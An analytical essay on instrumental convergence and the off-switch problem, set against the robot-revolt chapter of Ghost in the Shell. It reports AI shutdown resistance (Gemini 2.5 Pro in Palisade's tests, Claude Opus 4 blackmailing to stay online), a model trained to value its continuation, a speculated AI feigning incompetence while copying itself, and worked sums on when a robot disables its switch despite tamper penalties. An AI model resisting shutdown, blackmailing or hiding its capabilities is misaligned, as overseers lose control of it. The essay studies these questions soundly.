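# Would machines seek power or self-preservation as a means to ordinary tasks? The argument, the objections and the robot revolt in Ghost in the Shell

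## The dispute and its basic terms

Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals favour the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. AI safety researchers use it to predict how capable machines might behave. If it holds, a machine built for harmless work could try to keep itself running and acquire resources, even though nobody gave it a drive to survive or gain power. Critics reply that humans seek survival and power because of evolved drives, which machines lack.

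Unease about the off switch goes back to the early days of computing. In a 1951 radio address, Alan Turing considered keeping intelligent machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments". The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the modern argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008), warning that systems with harmless goals may still do harm unless their designers take care. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a mathematical study by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues of when a robot would let a person switch it off, opens with Turing's remark.

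### A robot on its way to the coffee

Most discussions start with a robot whose only instruction is to fetch a cup of coffee, and somebody who may press its off switch on the way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016) that the robot would have a strong incentive to disable the switch, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is off. On his account, self-preservation follows from the task and is neither innate nor something that people put in.

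On Russell's reasoning, the task alone gives the robot a reason to prevent the shutdown, since any chance of a shutdown is a chance that the coffee won't be fetched. But this reasoning applies only if the robot picks its actions by their likely results, can predict how the switch would affect the errand, and has nothing else in its goal that counts against interfering.

The content of the goal matters too. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) discusses the coffee case, then reverses it by supposing that the designers make being shut down the machine's primary goal. They get useful work from the machine either by adding that work as a second objective or by promising shutdown in return. Such a machine has no reason to protect its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead consider a robot that aims at whatever a particular human values but is unsure what that is. It can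 act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If the human reaches for the switch, that is evidence that the plan was bad, so the robot does best to wait and leave the switch working, as long as the human chooses sensibly. Once the robot is certain what the human values, the result holds only if the human is perfectly rational.

Russell has at times put the point too strongly, as when he told an interviewer that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself. Bostrom's version is the one worth debating. He wrote of "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", which leaves room for exceptions.

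### Goals, power and self-preservation

A system pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps to reach something else. For someone who plays the piano out of love for it, playing is a final goal and paying the tuner is an instrumental one. Survival can be either. Bostrom observes that humans often seem to value survival for itself. He contrasts this with an artificial agent, which could be designed to place no final value on its survival but would still, in many conditions, have an instrumental reason to survive.

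He also objects to Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge like those people feel. His counterexample is filing a tax return, which is a clear everyday case of instrumental convergence. Nobody has a drive to do it, but people with all sorts of aims do it because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with those aims.

A *goal-directed system* selects actions by their expected effect on an outcome, whether or not it feels anything. A car's navigation system is a simple example. It compares routes by expected arrival time and picks another when a road closes. A kettle that switches off at boiling point is not goal-directed in this sense, because it doesn't compare outcomes. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes artificial agents, very roughly, as AI systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that act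 in whatever ways they believe will best achieve those goals. In his view, large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are not particularly agentic on their own. They become more so inside a larger program in which a user states an objective, the model draws up a plan, and the software carries out the plan and feeds the results back. How well talk of goals fits such systems is open to question, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that the fit is simply assumed in many of the arguments.

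*Power*, in this literature, is the ability to bring about many different outcomes. This is broader than the everyday sense, and includes a full tank of petrol, a bunch of keys and some savings. The mathematical papers define power as average achievable value over a range of goals. Tarsney counts survival as a form of power because a system has at least some ability to pursue its goals while it is running and none once it stops. Resources and information also count as power.

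*Self-preservation* means behaviour that keeps a system running or keeps it from being replaced, whatever the cause. For example, a laptop preserves itself by slowing its processor when it overheats, because an engineer designed it to. *Shutdown resistance* is a narrower term for observed behaviour that prevents or delays a system's shutdown, again whatever the cause.

A *task-completion incentive*, by contrast, is defined by its cause. It is a reason to do something only because doing it makes an assigned task more likely to be finished. For example, a courier with a parcel due at noon fills up the van at eight to make the delivery. She may not care about the van at all, and once she has delivered the parcel, she no longer has this reason to fill the tank.

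### Three causes of the same behaviour

Suppose the coffee robot moves its arm in front of the switch as a hand comes near. It might do this because the movement helps with the task, because its makers built in the movement or rewarded it directly, or because its control system copied the pattern from human writing. Researchers have reported cases in language models that fit each explanation.

The clearest case of a model resisting shutdown because this seemed useful to its task comes from *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a short investigation by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models arrive at their outputs. The team used a test environment in which Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had seen language models resist shutdown. It analysed the reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concluded that the model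 was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main goal. When the team rewrote the prompt to say that complying with shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting in that environment.

Deliberate training can produce similar behaviour. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, published in July 2026, describes a model trained on example answers to treat its continued operation as worth preserving. One example answer to the question "Are you alive?" is that the model is not biologically alive, but that a shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. The researchers tested the model in 36 scenarios. In each, an auditor model talked with it for up to eight turns, and a separate judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for self-preserving reasoning or actions. One conversation scored 8 for open advocacy without refusal or deception.

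Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, now favours copying as the explanation for a well-known case of its own. In a 2025 test scenario, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to stay online. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company attributed this mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes more of the statement, in which Anthropic adds that the later stages of training at the time made the behaviour neither worse nor better.

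That is a company's belief about its own product, but a controlled experiment shows that the mechanism is possible. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on varying amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. More text about misaligned AI (AI with aims its makers did not intend) notably increased misaligned behaviour. More text about aligned AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The scores cover misaligned behaviour in general, so the experiment cannot settle what happened inside Claude.

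The robot's arm looks the same in all of these cases, but differences appear when circumstances change. Once the coffee is on the table, a robot that was guarding its switch in order to deliver the coffee has no further reason to do so, while a robot trained to protect itself keeps guarding it. A robot that reproduces a pattern from fiction might do either, depending on how closely the scene resembles the stories.

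Asking a machine for its reasons gives only limited evidence of what drives its behavior. The trained model in *Shared SFT Lessons* cites unfinished work, which sounds like an incentive to complete its task, but it gives this reason because the example answers it was trained on did.

Self-preservation supports the instrumental convergence thesis only if it arises because it is useful to the task, since the thesis is a prediction about systems whose history and final goal are unknown. Bostrom distinguished three ways to predict a machine's motives: knowing what its designers put in, knowing the human template from which it inherits its motives, and working out which steps would serve almost any goal. For the second, he had in mind copies of human brains, to which a model trained on human text is a looser parallel. If self-preservation comes from training, how widely it spreads depends on what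 developers choose to train. If it comes from old science fiction, developers can change the training text. Neither explanation can be used to predict the behavior of a system with different training and a different goal. An incentive to complete the task would apply to every system whose task a shutdown would interrupt, though one such case is far from enough to establish the "wide range" that the thesis claims.

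Training also blurs these distinctions. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, from August 2026, reports that Palisade's researchers suggest reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful results, may teach models to work around obstacles when they train on mathematics and coding problems. A shutdown is one such obstacle, and a habit learned because it helped with tasks might persist where it doesn't help. An older paper, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), raises the related difficulty that power-seeking often leads to useful results, which people reward. Penalising it whenever someone notices could then end up rewarding models for seeking power discreetly.

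### Having a reason, acting on it, succeeding

Arguments about dangerous machines often conflate three claims: that a machine has some reason to gain power, that it will act on that reason, and that it will succeed against humans who oppose it.

Bostrom's definition already includes the step from having a reason to acting on it. He says that certain things would raise the chances of an agent's goal being realised, "implying that" many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad separates these two claims and calls them Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. An agent with several goals may not take a step that would help with one if it conflicts with another. He adds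 that pursuit comes in degrees. Most people want to be paid every month, but very few want to run the world. An argument for catastrophe therefore has to show that machines would pursue power to an extreme degree, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

The claim that machines would succeed in gaining power needs a separate argument from the claim that they would seek it. In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the case for catastrophe, which Thorstad sets out, one premise is that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways, and another is that this will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity. Tarsney also uses a separate premise that a superhuman agent that values power would be a catastrophic risk. One reason he gives is that such an agent would probably get the power it sought.

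This report is about whether an ordinary task gives a machine a reason to protect itself and gather power, and whether machines act on such reasons. Whether a machine would win a conflict with humans matters here only to the extent that the chance of losing affects what it has reason to try.

### The two positions

Both camps hold that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals. Bostrom's version of this idea, the orthogonality thesis, is that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, make nearly the same point in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), writing that intelligence supplies the means to a goal but never the goal itself. They and the defenders of instrumental convergence draw opposite conclusions from this idea.

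Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell argue that having a goal is enough to give a machine a reason to protect itself. Omohundro's example in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) is a chess robot, which should try to stay on because it plays no chess while it is off. In a public exchange with LeCun and Zador in 2019, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell described a toy model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee and can disable a human who might switch it off. The robot's best plan includes disabling the human, and Russell stressed that he had put in no hatred, emotions or survival instinct. On this view, a machine designed without a drive for dominance can still plan to protect itself, so designers have to counteract this deliberately, and they often get objectives wrong. Russell's example was Facebook,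 which had maximised click-throughs for years before dropping them as a target.

LeCun, Zador and those who agree with them make the missing-motive objection, that machines lack what makes humans seek power. Natural selection gave animals survival instincts, but AI systems never went through it. Zador and LeCun add that dominance seems to be linked more closely to testosterone than to intelligence, and cite female Asian elephants, which are clever and cooperative and have no clear dominance hierarchy. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in a passage that appears in *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), thinks that stories of robot takeover project an alpha-male psychology onto intelligence. HumanProgress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* argues that properly designed systems have conditional goals under outside control, and so need no ambition to survive. LeCun also answered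 the coffee case in the 2019 debate. He said that once the robot has delivered the coffee, its self-preservation disappears and anyone can turn it off. He also said that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than hardwired objectives, and that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. In a chapter of an earlier work of fiction, Masamune Shirow's manga *Ghost in the Shell*, small walking tanks called Fuchikoma debate a revolt against humans and find no reason for one.

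## The robot revolt in Ghost in the Shell

Shirow's manga first ran in a Japanese magazine for young adults in 1989 and 1990. Its eleven stories take place between March 2029 and September 2030 and follow Public Security Section 9, a government commando unit. Major Motoko Kusanagi, whose body is a machine except for her human brain, leads the unit in the field. According to a Fanbase Press essay, discussion of the blurring line between artificial and human life runs throughout the plots.

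Section 9's agents ride in Fuchikomas, one-person, four-legged tanks that can also carry out orders with nobody on board. According to the fan-written Ghost in the Shell Wiki, Fuchikomas are curious and childlike, have emotions, and can override prohibitions. Because they are military hardware, they lack the usual safeguards. Every night, or after a mission, they share their experiences, so they all have much the same memories and personality.

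### The debate among the tanks

The revolt takes up the short fourth chapter, which the Ghost in the Shell Wiki lists as "Megatech Machine 1 - Revolt of the Robots". Shirow plays it for laughs. TV Tropes, a collaborative catalogue of storytelling devices, recounts that one Fuchikoma tries to stir up the others against the humans and demands that humans show robots respect. In its account, when another asks what they would do afterwards, the first realizes that everything it wanted, such as having humans change its oil, is already happening. The other units oppose the plan because they see no merit in rebelling. Kusanagi had programmed one unit to propose the revolt.

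A television adaptation by the studio Science SARU includes the scene in its third episode, dated 20 July in Prime Video's *THE GHOST IN THE SHELL* (2026). The 25-minute episode also covers the end of the previous story and the next chapter, about the making of a cyborg body. In *Ghost in the Shell Episodes 1-3*, a review for Anime News Network, Kevin Cormack praises the series' fidelity to the manga. He describes the scene as an amusing sketch that parodies robot insurrection, with the Major one step ahead of everyone, including the AIs.

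Other reviewers disagree about what happens in it. *Science SARU's Ghost in the Shell (2026)* (In Asian Spaces, 2026) describes Kusanagi hijacking the Fuchikomas through her cyberbrain, a brain with computer hardware attached, and running manipulative scenarios through their shared programming to prevent an AI takeover. *The Ghost in the Shell* (With Eyes East, 2026) describes the Fuchikomas as plotting to conquer mankind whenever people leave them alone or their software glitches. The reviewer treats it as a rule of Shirow's fiction that childish artificial minds tend to revolt unless somebody supervises them.

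That rule is hard to reconcile with the manga chapter. If Kusanagi wrote the proposal, it is little evidence of what a Fuchikoma would propose on its own, and the robots who had no such instruction decided against it. The scene may just be easy to misread on screen. Cormack complains that explanations go by too fast and that the subtitled version leaves the on-screen text untranslated.

Kusanagi evidently doesn't take the robots' loyalty for granted. The wiki connects her test with their emotions, which are also why Section 9 monitors them for instability. Planting a proposal is a sensible test, since she can see how the others respond without waiting for a real conspiracy. But their unanimous refusal is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the units merge their experiences every night and are close to being one machine that refused several times. They also refused when they had what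 they wanted, so she learns little about how they would answer if they didn't.

The test also exposes a danger that doesn't depend on the other robots' answer. Kusanagi could program a Fuchikoma to argue for revolt, and presumably so could anyone else with her access. In KrASIA's 2025 interview *AI will not change humans, says “Ghost in the Shell” creator*, Shirow says he finds human beings more frightening than AI.

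### The reasoning behind the refusal

The robots' argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A revolt is worth making only if the robots would gain something by it.
2. Humans already provide what the robots want.
3. The robots depend on humans to provide it.
4. So a revolt has no merit.

The joke about the oil implies that the Fuchikomas depend on humans. The conclusion doesn't require this dependence, because a revolt that gains nothing is pointless even for robots that can look after themselves. But dependence means the Fuchikomas could also lose something by revolting. If they won, they would have to force the humans to go on changing their oil or find a way to do it themselves.

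This comic scene only partly resembles the missing-motive objection. The machines that Zador and LeCun describe would have no interest in a revolt, but the Fuchikomas have emotions and wants. They reject the plan after comparing life after a revolt with their present life, as a goal-directed system would. Omohundro and Russell could accept every step of the robots' argument and still worry, because the same reasoning might favour revolt if the robots' circumstances changed.

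The claim that humans already provide what the robots want has an easy counterexample. In the fifth episode of the 2026 series, the Fuchikomas demand natural oil in place of the flavourless synthetic kind, and Kusanagi replies only "Denied". With Eyes East reports that her colleague Batou indulges them anyway, and that his own Fuchikoma locks up during the climax because of it. So the robots do have an unmet want, and they don't rebel over it. This fits the first premise if "gain" means net gain, because better oil is a small benefit and a revolt would put the whole supply at risk. The refusal was also justified, since the natural oil turned out to be bad for the machine. A robot that wanted something more important, and could get it with less risk, might have more reason to rebel.

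The argument also has a gap, because the Fuchikomas ask only whether humans are looking after them now, not whether this will continue. Russell's coffee robot may be just as well supplied, but it resists because it expects to be interrupted. To block Russell's argument, the second premise would have to be that humans provide what the robots want *and will keep doing so*. Section 9 has not promised this, at least in this chapter.

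The robots also count only their own comforts as a gain, and nobody in the debate brings up a mission. Suppose that Kusanagi orders a Fuchikoma to guard a building until morning, and a mechanic comes at midnight to switch it off for servicing. Even with all the oil it could want, the robot may have a task-completion incentive to keep the mechanic away, because it can't guard anything while it is off. It could act on this without overthrowing anyone, by moving out of reach or claiming that the service can wait. The Fuchikomas reject a revolt, which is about the most drastic and demanding form of resistance, but that doesn't show what they would do about a small inconvenience in the middle of a job.

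Machines' dependence on humans might not last either. In the 2025 interview, Shirow joked that an AI with a mind of its own might feign incompetence while it secretly improved itself, spread copies of its code across the internet and waited for people to upgrade its power sources and automation. He speculated that it would stay hidden until it could replicate without human help, and could then take control of society. He wasn't making a forecast, but the hidden AI could agree with the Fuchikomas that a revolt is pointless while machines need people, and still plan for a time when they don't. If a machine reasons this way, its good behaviour while it depends on people is weak evidence about what it will do later, and a test like Kusanagi's could miss the problem entirely.

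### Machines with other reasons

A Philosopher's Blog (2024) observes that fictional robots tend to rebel from one of two motives. One is mistreatment, which would lead people to rebel too. The Fuchikomas are well kept and have little mistreatment to complain of, although Kusanagi's unit did demand respect. Other machines in Shirow's manga have much better reason to rebel over how they are treated.

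In the sixth chapter, "Robot Rondo", robots attack humans, and Section 9 traces a group of them to a manufacturer called Hanka Precision Instruments. The company has been using "ghost dubbing", a way of copying a person's mind, or "ghost", into another body. The copy is more limited or less sane than the original, who suffers brain damage and eventually dies. Hanka copies the minds of smuggled children. In its blurb for *Ghost in the Shell #3 (of 8)*, the publisher Dark Horse explains the result by saying that anyone who patterns a robot's mind on a human template is also "transcribing hopes and fears". Bostrom's idea of predicting a machine's motives from its human template fits this case, since a robot with a child's mind would fear harm because the child did, whether or not it had been assigned a task.

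The copied minds don't explain all of the violence. Reactor describes the androids as reprogrammed to attack their owners, which would mean that somebody deliberately helped cause the attacks. The blurb's phrase about a factory worker's "cry for help" also suggests this. Most of the robots that the police round up have no connection with the children. Cormack, in *Ghost in the Shell Episode 4*, notes that only a tiny proportion belong to the model under investigation. The rest are mainly obsolete sex robots and other leisure models whose owners dumped them for newer ones, and he leaves open whether they have faulty software or resent being thrown away. A Section 9 officer in the manga favours resentment: he thinks the robots just want people to stop throwing them away. That would be a humanlike motive in machines that, as far as anyone in the story knows, weren't copied from humans. "Robot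 Rondo" illustrates inherited motives well only for the robots with children's minds, and even they may have needed reprogramming before they attacked.

The Puppeteer, a hacker who turns out to be an artificial mind, is a clearer case of a machine that wants to survive. Officials call it "a program designed for self-preservation" that came out of a rogue government experiment, but it claims to be a life-form that arose spontaneously from "the sea of information". It may protect itself because somebody built it to, as the officials' description implies, or it may value its own existence without anyone having intended it, as living things often seem to. On either account, survival is a final goal for the Puppeteer, rather than a means to another task as it is for the coffee robot.

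In the last chapter, it explains that an exact copy would not protect it, because one virus could destroy both. Copies with slight variations would reinforce one another's defects when they merged. So it asks to merge with Kusanagi, and she agrees. Copying and merging are instrumental goals here, because they are means to survival. The plan also shows how loosely a machine might understand self-preservation, since both partners accept that the merger will change them. But none of this supports the claim that an *ordinary* task leads to self-preservation. Both sides of the dispute would expect a machine that starts out wanting to survive to look for ways to do so.

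The Tachikomas are harder to classify. They replaced the Fuchikomas in the television series *Stand Alone Complex*, directed by Kenji Kamiyama, and the wiki describes their AI as considerably more advanced. According to the synopsis in Criterion Channel's *GHOST IN THE SHELL* (2003), one of them begins to act strangely in the twelfth episode after a day with a little girl, and something alarms Section 9. By the fifteenth, the Tachikomas are afraid that Section 9 will scrap them, a concern about the future that the Fuchikomas never raised. The Tachikomas have good reason to doubt that humans will keep them, but they still don't revolt.

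Their fear seems to come with the individuality they develop through experience, so neither a built-in instruction nor a copied human mind explains it very well. It could be instrumental, since a scrapped tank is no use to Section 9, or it could be a plain wish to go on living. At the end of the second season, *2nd GIG*, the Tachikomas sacrifice their own AI systems to prevent a nuclear detonation, which rules out survival as a goal that overrides everything else. A machine that valued survival only as a means would give it up if dying served its goal better, just as a coffee robot would let itself be switched off if that somehow got the coffee delivered. But a machine that valued survival for its own sake, and other people's lives more, would make the same choice, as people sometimes do, so the sacrifice is consistent with both readings of their fear.

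### What a story can contribute

The Fuchikoma chapter is useful because it makes the premises easy to see and change. Anyone who doubts that the robots have no reason to revolt can imagine the story without the oil changes, or with robots that change their own oil, and consider whether their refusal still makes sense. An abstract argument would need the same premises, but they would be easier to overlook. Fiction also lets an author decide why a machine acts as it does. Shirow can tell his readers that Kusanagi programmed the call for revolt, or that a robot has a child's mind, and that is true within the story, whereas researchers who watch a real system resist a shutdown have to infer the cause.

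The manga is not evidence of how likely any of this is in reality, because Shirow chose what the Fuchikomas want and chose to have humans supply it. In Kodansha's *Original author Shirow Masamune talks about "Ghost in the Shell" #02* (2023), he calls them the easiest characters to draw, and says he gives only them autonomy and a personality and then follows their course. "So they sort of move on their own", he says. He is describing how he writes, and the Fuchikomas still do what he finds natural for a cheerful, childlike tank, with no real one to observe. In the same manga, he found it natural for discarded robots to attack people. Counting the rebellious and contented machines in his stories, or in science fiction generally, would measure what authors like to write about.

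In *Rude mechanicals*, an essay for the Australian magazine Overland, John Bailey (2014) complains that the robot uprising has become so familiar in fiction "that we take it for a future". He thinks an android uprising is about as likely as a revolution by chimpanzees. His complaint is fair, but it doesn't support that comparison, because a clichéd prediction can still come true. The complaint also applies to stories with a happier outcome. The Fuchikomas' argument is sound if its premises are true of them. Whether a real machine would reach the same conclusion depends on what it is trying to do, how much people obstruct it and how much it still needs them.

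## The argument that most goals reward survival and resources

The Fuchikomas judged the revolt by what it would do for their own comfort. The argument for instrumental convergence starts instead from a machine that has only a task. Omohundro's example was a chess robot, which can't play chess while it is off. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute presentation of his paper, Omohundro (2009) predicted that without very careful design such a robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, and said he didn't care what the goal was or how engineers had built the system.

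In the paper behind the talk, Omohundro called these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A docile chess robot would therefore not refute him if its designers had worked to make it that way.

Four years later Bostrom made the more cautious claim that an agent would care instrumentally about its survival "to some degree". He also focused on superintelligent agents, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it.

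Russell made the argument famous with the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. A slide by Russell (2017) has the line "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and *You Can't Fetch the Coffee If You're Dead* recounts how he used the example in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). His later slides end with the robot concluding that it must disable its off switch.

That "must" is too strong. If nobody is likely to touch the switch, the robot can fetch the coffee and leave the switch alone. Russell's warning also covers a narrower range of machines than Omohundro's "any design". It applies to the standard model of AI described in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest.

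### The instrumental goals and the reasons for them

Bostrom's five instrumental goals are the first five in the table. Omohundro does not list technology separately, but he covers part of it under the efficient use of resources. He also lists self-knowledge and consistent choices, which Bostrom does not.

| Instrumental goal | Why it would help | When the reason weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | A system that is still running can go on working towards its goal | Copies or successors will do the same work |
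| Keeping the same final goal | A later version with a different goal would work towards something else | A change of goal would win others' trust, or storing the goal costs more than it is worth |
| Self-improvement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions, and one improvement pays off from then on | Good advice is available, or the improvement costs too much time and effort |
| Better technology | The same inputs yield more of what the system is trying to produce | Developing the technology and learning to use it cost more than it saves |
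| Resources | Space, time, matter and energy can serve almost any goal | Resources are expensive to get, or rivals already hold them |
| Self-knowledge | A system that changes its own design needs to predict the effects | The system has no way to change itself |
| Consistent choices | Nobody can exploit contradictions in what it prefers | Nobody is around to exploit them |

Omohundro and Bostrom disagree about whether advanced machines would become consistent. Omohundro gives the example of a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, wasting time and fuel. He argued that a self-improving machine would look for every such weakness in itself and would come to behave like the rational agent of economics, which gives every outcome a score (its "utility") and picks the action with the highest expected score. Bostrom saw no strong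 general reason to expect this. An agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by holding some incoherent beliefs, and it saves the effort of fixing them. If Bostrom is right, advanced machines may stay somewhat incoherent, and nobody can assume that intelligence alone will make a system pursue one goal single-mindedly.

Self-preservation also covers more than keeping one machine switched on. Bostrom points out that a program that can copy itself need not care much about any particular copy, and that the continuity of its goal may matter more to it than survival in the usual sense. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that a system would gain from spreading its copies over different places, but would usually still protect itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. So a program that lets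 an engineer delete it may lose nothing by its own standard if another copy is running elsewhere.

The argument about resource acquisition has the most alarming version and needs the most assumptions. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence with no rivals and mature technology, which could launch a single self-reproducing space probe and let its copies colonise everything within reach. Expansion would take so little effort that it could be worthwhile even for an agent that cared only about its home planet, since it could use the surplus resources to build defences. But he says that agents without easy ways of acquiring resources may often find it not worth the effort. A coffee robot with an ordinary battery and budget has no reason to colonise space, though it does have a reason to carry some change.

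### Why a clever machine might keep a foolish goal

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. It is meant to answer the objection that a machine clever enough to outwit its owners would also see that a cup of coffee isn't worth the trouble. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A machine could be very intelligent in this sense and still aim only at counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

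The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without some desire, but Bostrom does not rely on that view. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them. Even if there are moral facts that would move anyone who fully grasped them, a machine could be excellent at planning and lack the faculty needed to grasp them. *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) tests the theory against moral realism, the view that moral facts exist, and against the fact that human motives seldom reduce to one final goal.

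Orthogonality, the idea that great planning ability may serve a trivial aim, broadens the implications of instrumental convergence. Without it, one could accept that every goal favours survival and still expect any really intelligent machine to have good goals. Bostrom describes a machine that calculates the digits of pi and cooperates with people because cooperation gets more digits calculated. If it came to expect that destroying humanity would get more digits calculated, it would stop cooperating.

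The orthogonality thesis, however, is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a combination can be logically possible without being easy to build. The thesis therefore does not settle which goals engineers are likely to produce when they train a machine on human language and reward it for helping people. Much of the disagreement about real systems is over this question.

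### The five premises and the coffee robot

Put together, these arguments predict that a machine will act to protect itself or gather resources when five things are true:

1. It chooses actions by their expected effect on a goal.
2. Staying on and having resources help with most goals.
3. It can see that they help.
4. It has the means to secure them.
5. Nothing in its goal or its training outweighs the gain.

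Premise 2 is the general claim about goals. The other four are about a particular machine, and if any of them is false, the machine won't behave as predicted.

Suppose the coffee robot succeeds 95% of the time if it stays on, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. A delivered coffee scores 1 and anything else scores 0. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. Disabling the switch cuts the risk of shutdown to 1% and raises the expected score to 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405. A robot that maximizes its expected score will therefore disable the switch, even though the calculation includes no fear or wish to live.

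By the same calculation, the case for resources can be much weaker. With the switch left alone, a spare battery that raised the success rate from 95% to 97% would raise the score by only 0.018, to 0.873, so a small delay or expense would cancel the gain. Tampering with the switch may have drawbacks too. If it delayed the robot so much that its success rate while running fell below about 86%, leaving the switch alone would be the better plan.

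Designers could also penalize tampering. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a model by the philosopher Elliott Thornley in which an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or try to press it. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent that even slightly prefers what it expects with the button unpressed will reliably prevent the press. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what results, not about whether it has interfered with the button. A penalty for tampering drops that assumption. In the coffee case, any penalty above 0.0855 reverses the choice. With a penalty of 0.1, disabling the switch scores 0.8405, less than the 0.855 for leaving it alone.

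A fixed penalty can become too small. The gain from tampering is the robot's success rate multiplied by the cut in shutdown risk, so it grows with the risk. If the chance of a shutdown rises from 10% to 12%, the gain is 0.95 × 0.11 = 0.1045, and the robot disables the switch despite the penalty of 0.1. If the coffee is for an important guest and counts double, the gain at the original 10% is 0.171. A penalty that works on a normal day may therefore fail when people are most inclined to press the switch, perhaps because the robot is misbehaving. A much larger penalty would solve that problem, but only for the actions it covers. A penalty for touching the switch, for example, may not apply to taking a route where nobody can reach it.

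### Whether trained systems pursue goals

The sums assume that the robot has a goal and compares plans by it. Engineers train modern AI systems, often by reinforcement learning, rather than writing goals into them in this way. *Two Notions of a Goal* takes up an objection by Alex Turner, who also worked on the best-known theorems about power-seeking. He argues that reward is not the optimisation target, so training a system with reward doesn't necessarily make it want reward.

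Turner imagines a person training a robot to tidy up by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. Each press strengthens whatever processing led up to it, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot won't necessarily come to aim at button presses, because the rewarded behaviour didn't come from thinking about the button. Evolution is a rough parallel. It selected humans for how well they passed on their genes, yet few people plan their lives around that.

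This undermines the step from "we rewarded it for X" to "it maximises X". It weakens premise 1 less than it may seem to, because Turner expects training to produce systems that steer towards things like tidy rooms. His argument itself uses instrumental convergence. A robot that cares about tidying has a reason not to press the reward button, since pressing it would train the robot to care about the button and the rubbish would stay on the floor. He has since conceded that thoughts about reward could arise early in language models, which learn from human text before anyone rewards them, and that training might then strengthen those thoughts.

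*Two Notions of a Goal* distinguishes a success metric, which training uses to improve a system, from a target state, which the system works towards. If training stops before release, only the target state guides the system's later behaviour. Premise 1 requires the system to have a target state, which may differ from the success metric.

The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed that advanced AI could instead be a range of services with bounded tasks. A translation service turns one text into another and stops, so whether it is running tomorrow makes no difference to today's translation. A chess program can be a very strong planner and still be harmless if it searches only among legal chess moves, which don't include unplugging the opponent or guarding the power cable. The weakness of this proposal is that customers also want whole jobs done. Once someone connects the services to a planner that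 can use a web browser and a command line, the planner is no longer as limited as the chess program, even if each service still is.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini accept that language models can act as agents. As Thorstad reports, they stress that these models show a high degree of moral understanding and so are much less prone to exploit a badly worded goal. Such an agent would understand "fetch the coffee" as a person would, as a request to fetch it without hurting anyone. That makes it different from Omohundro's chess robot. But an ability to answer moral questions mainly shows that a model knows what somebody meant. It is weaker evidence that the model will give that meaning enough weight over a long and frustrating task.

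The long-running agents of 2025 and 2026 have weakened the objection that language models only produce text. Such an agent checks the result of each step and tries something else when one fails, so it is goal-directed in the sense used here while it works. A system can reach the wrong conclusion about the coffee just by comparing two plans and preferring the one more likely to succeed. It doesn't have to be the perfectly consistent maximiser of economic theory.

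These agents are weaker evidence for a *lasting* goal. Their assignment usually comes from the user's instructions and can change when the instructions do. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, stopped resisting shutdown after researchers rewrote its prompt. Two runs of the same agent may also handle the same assignment differently. Premise 1 is therefore plausible for these systems while a job lasts, but much less certain afterwards. A goal that lasts for one job is enough for a task-completion incentive, but the machine in Bostrom's space-colonisation story would keep one goal for millions of years.

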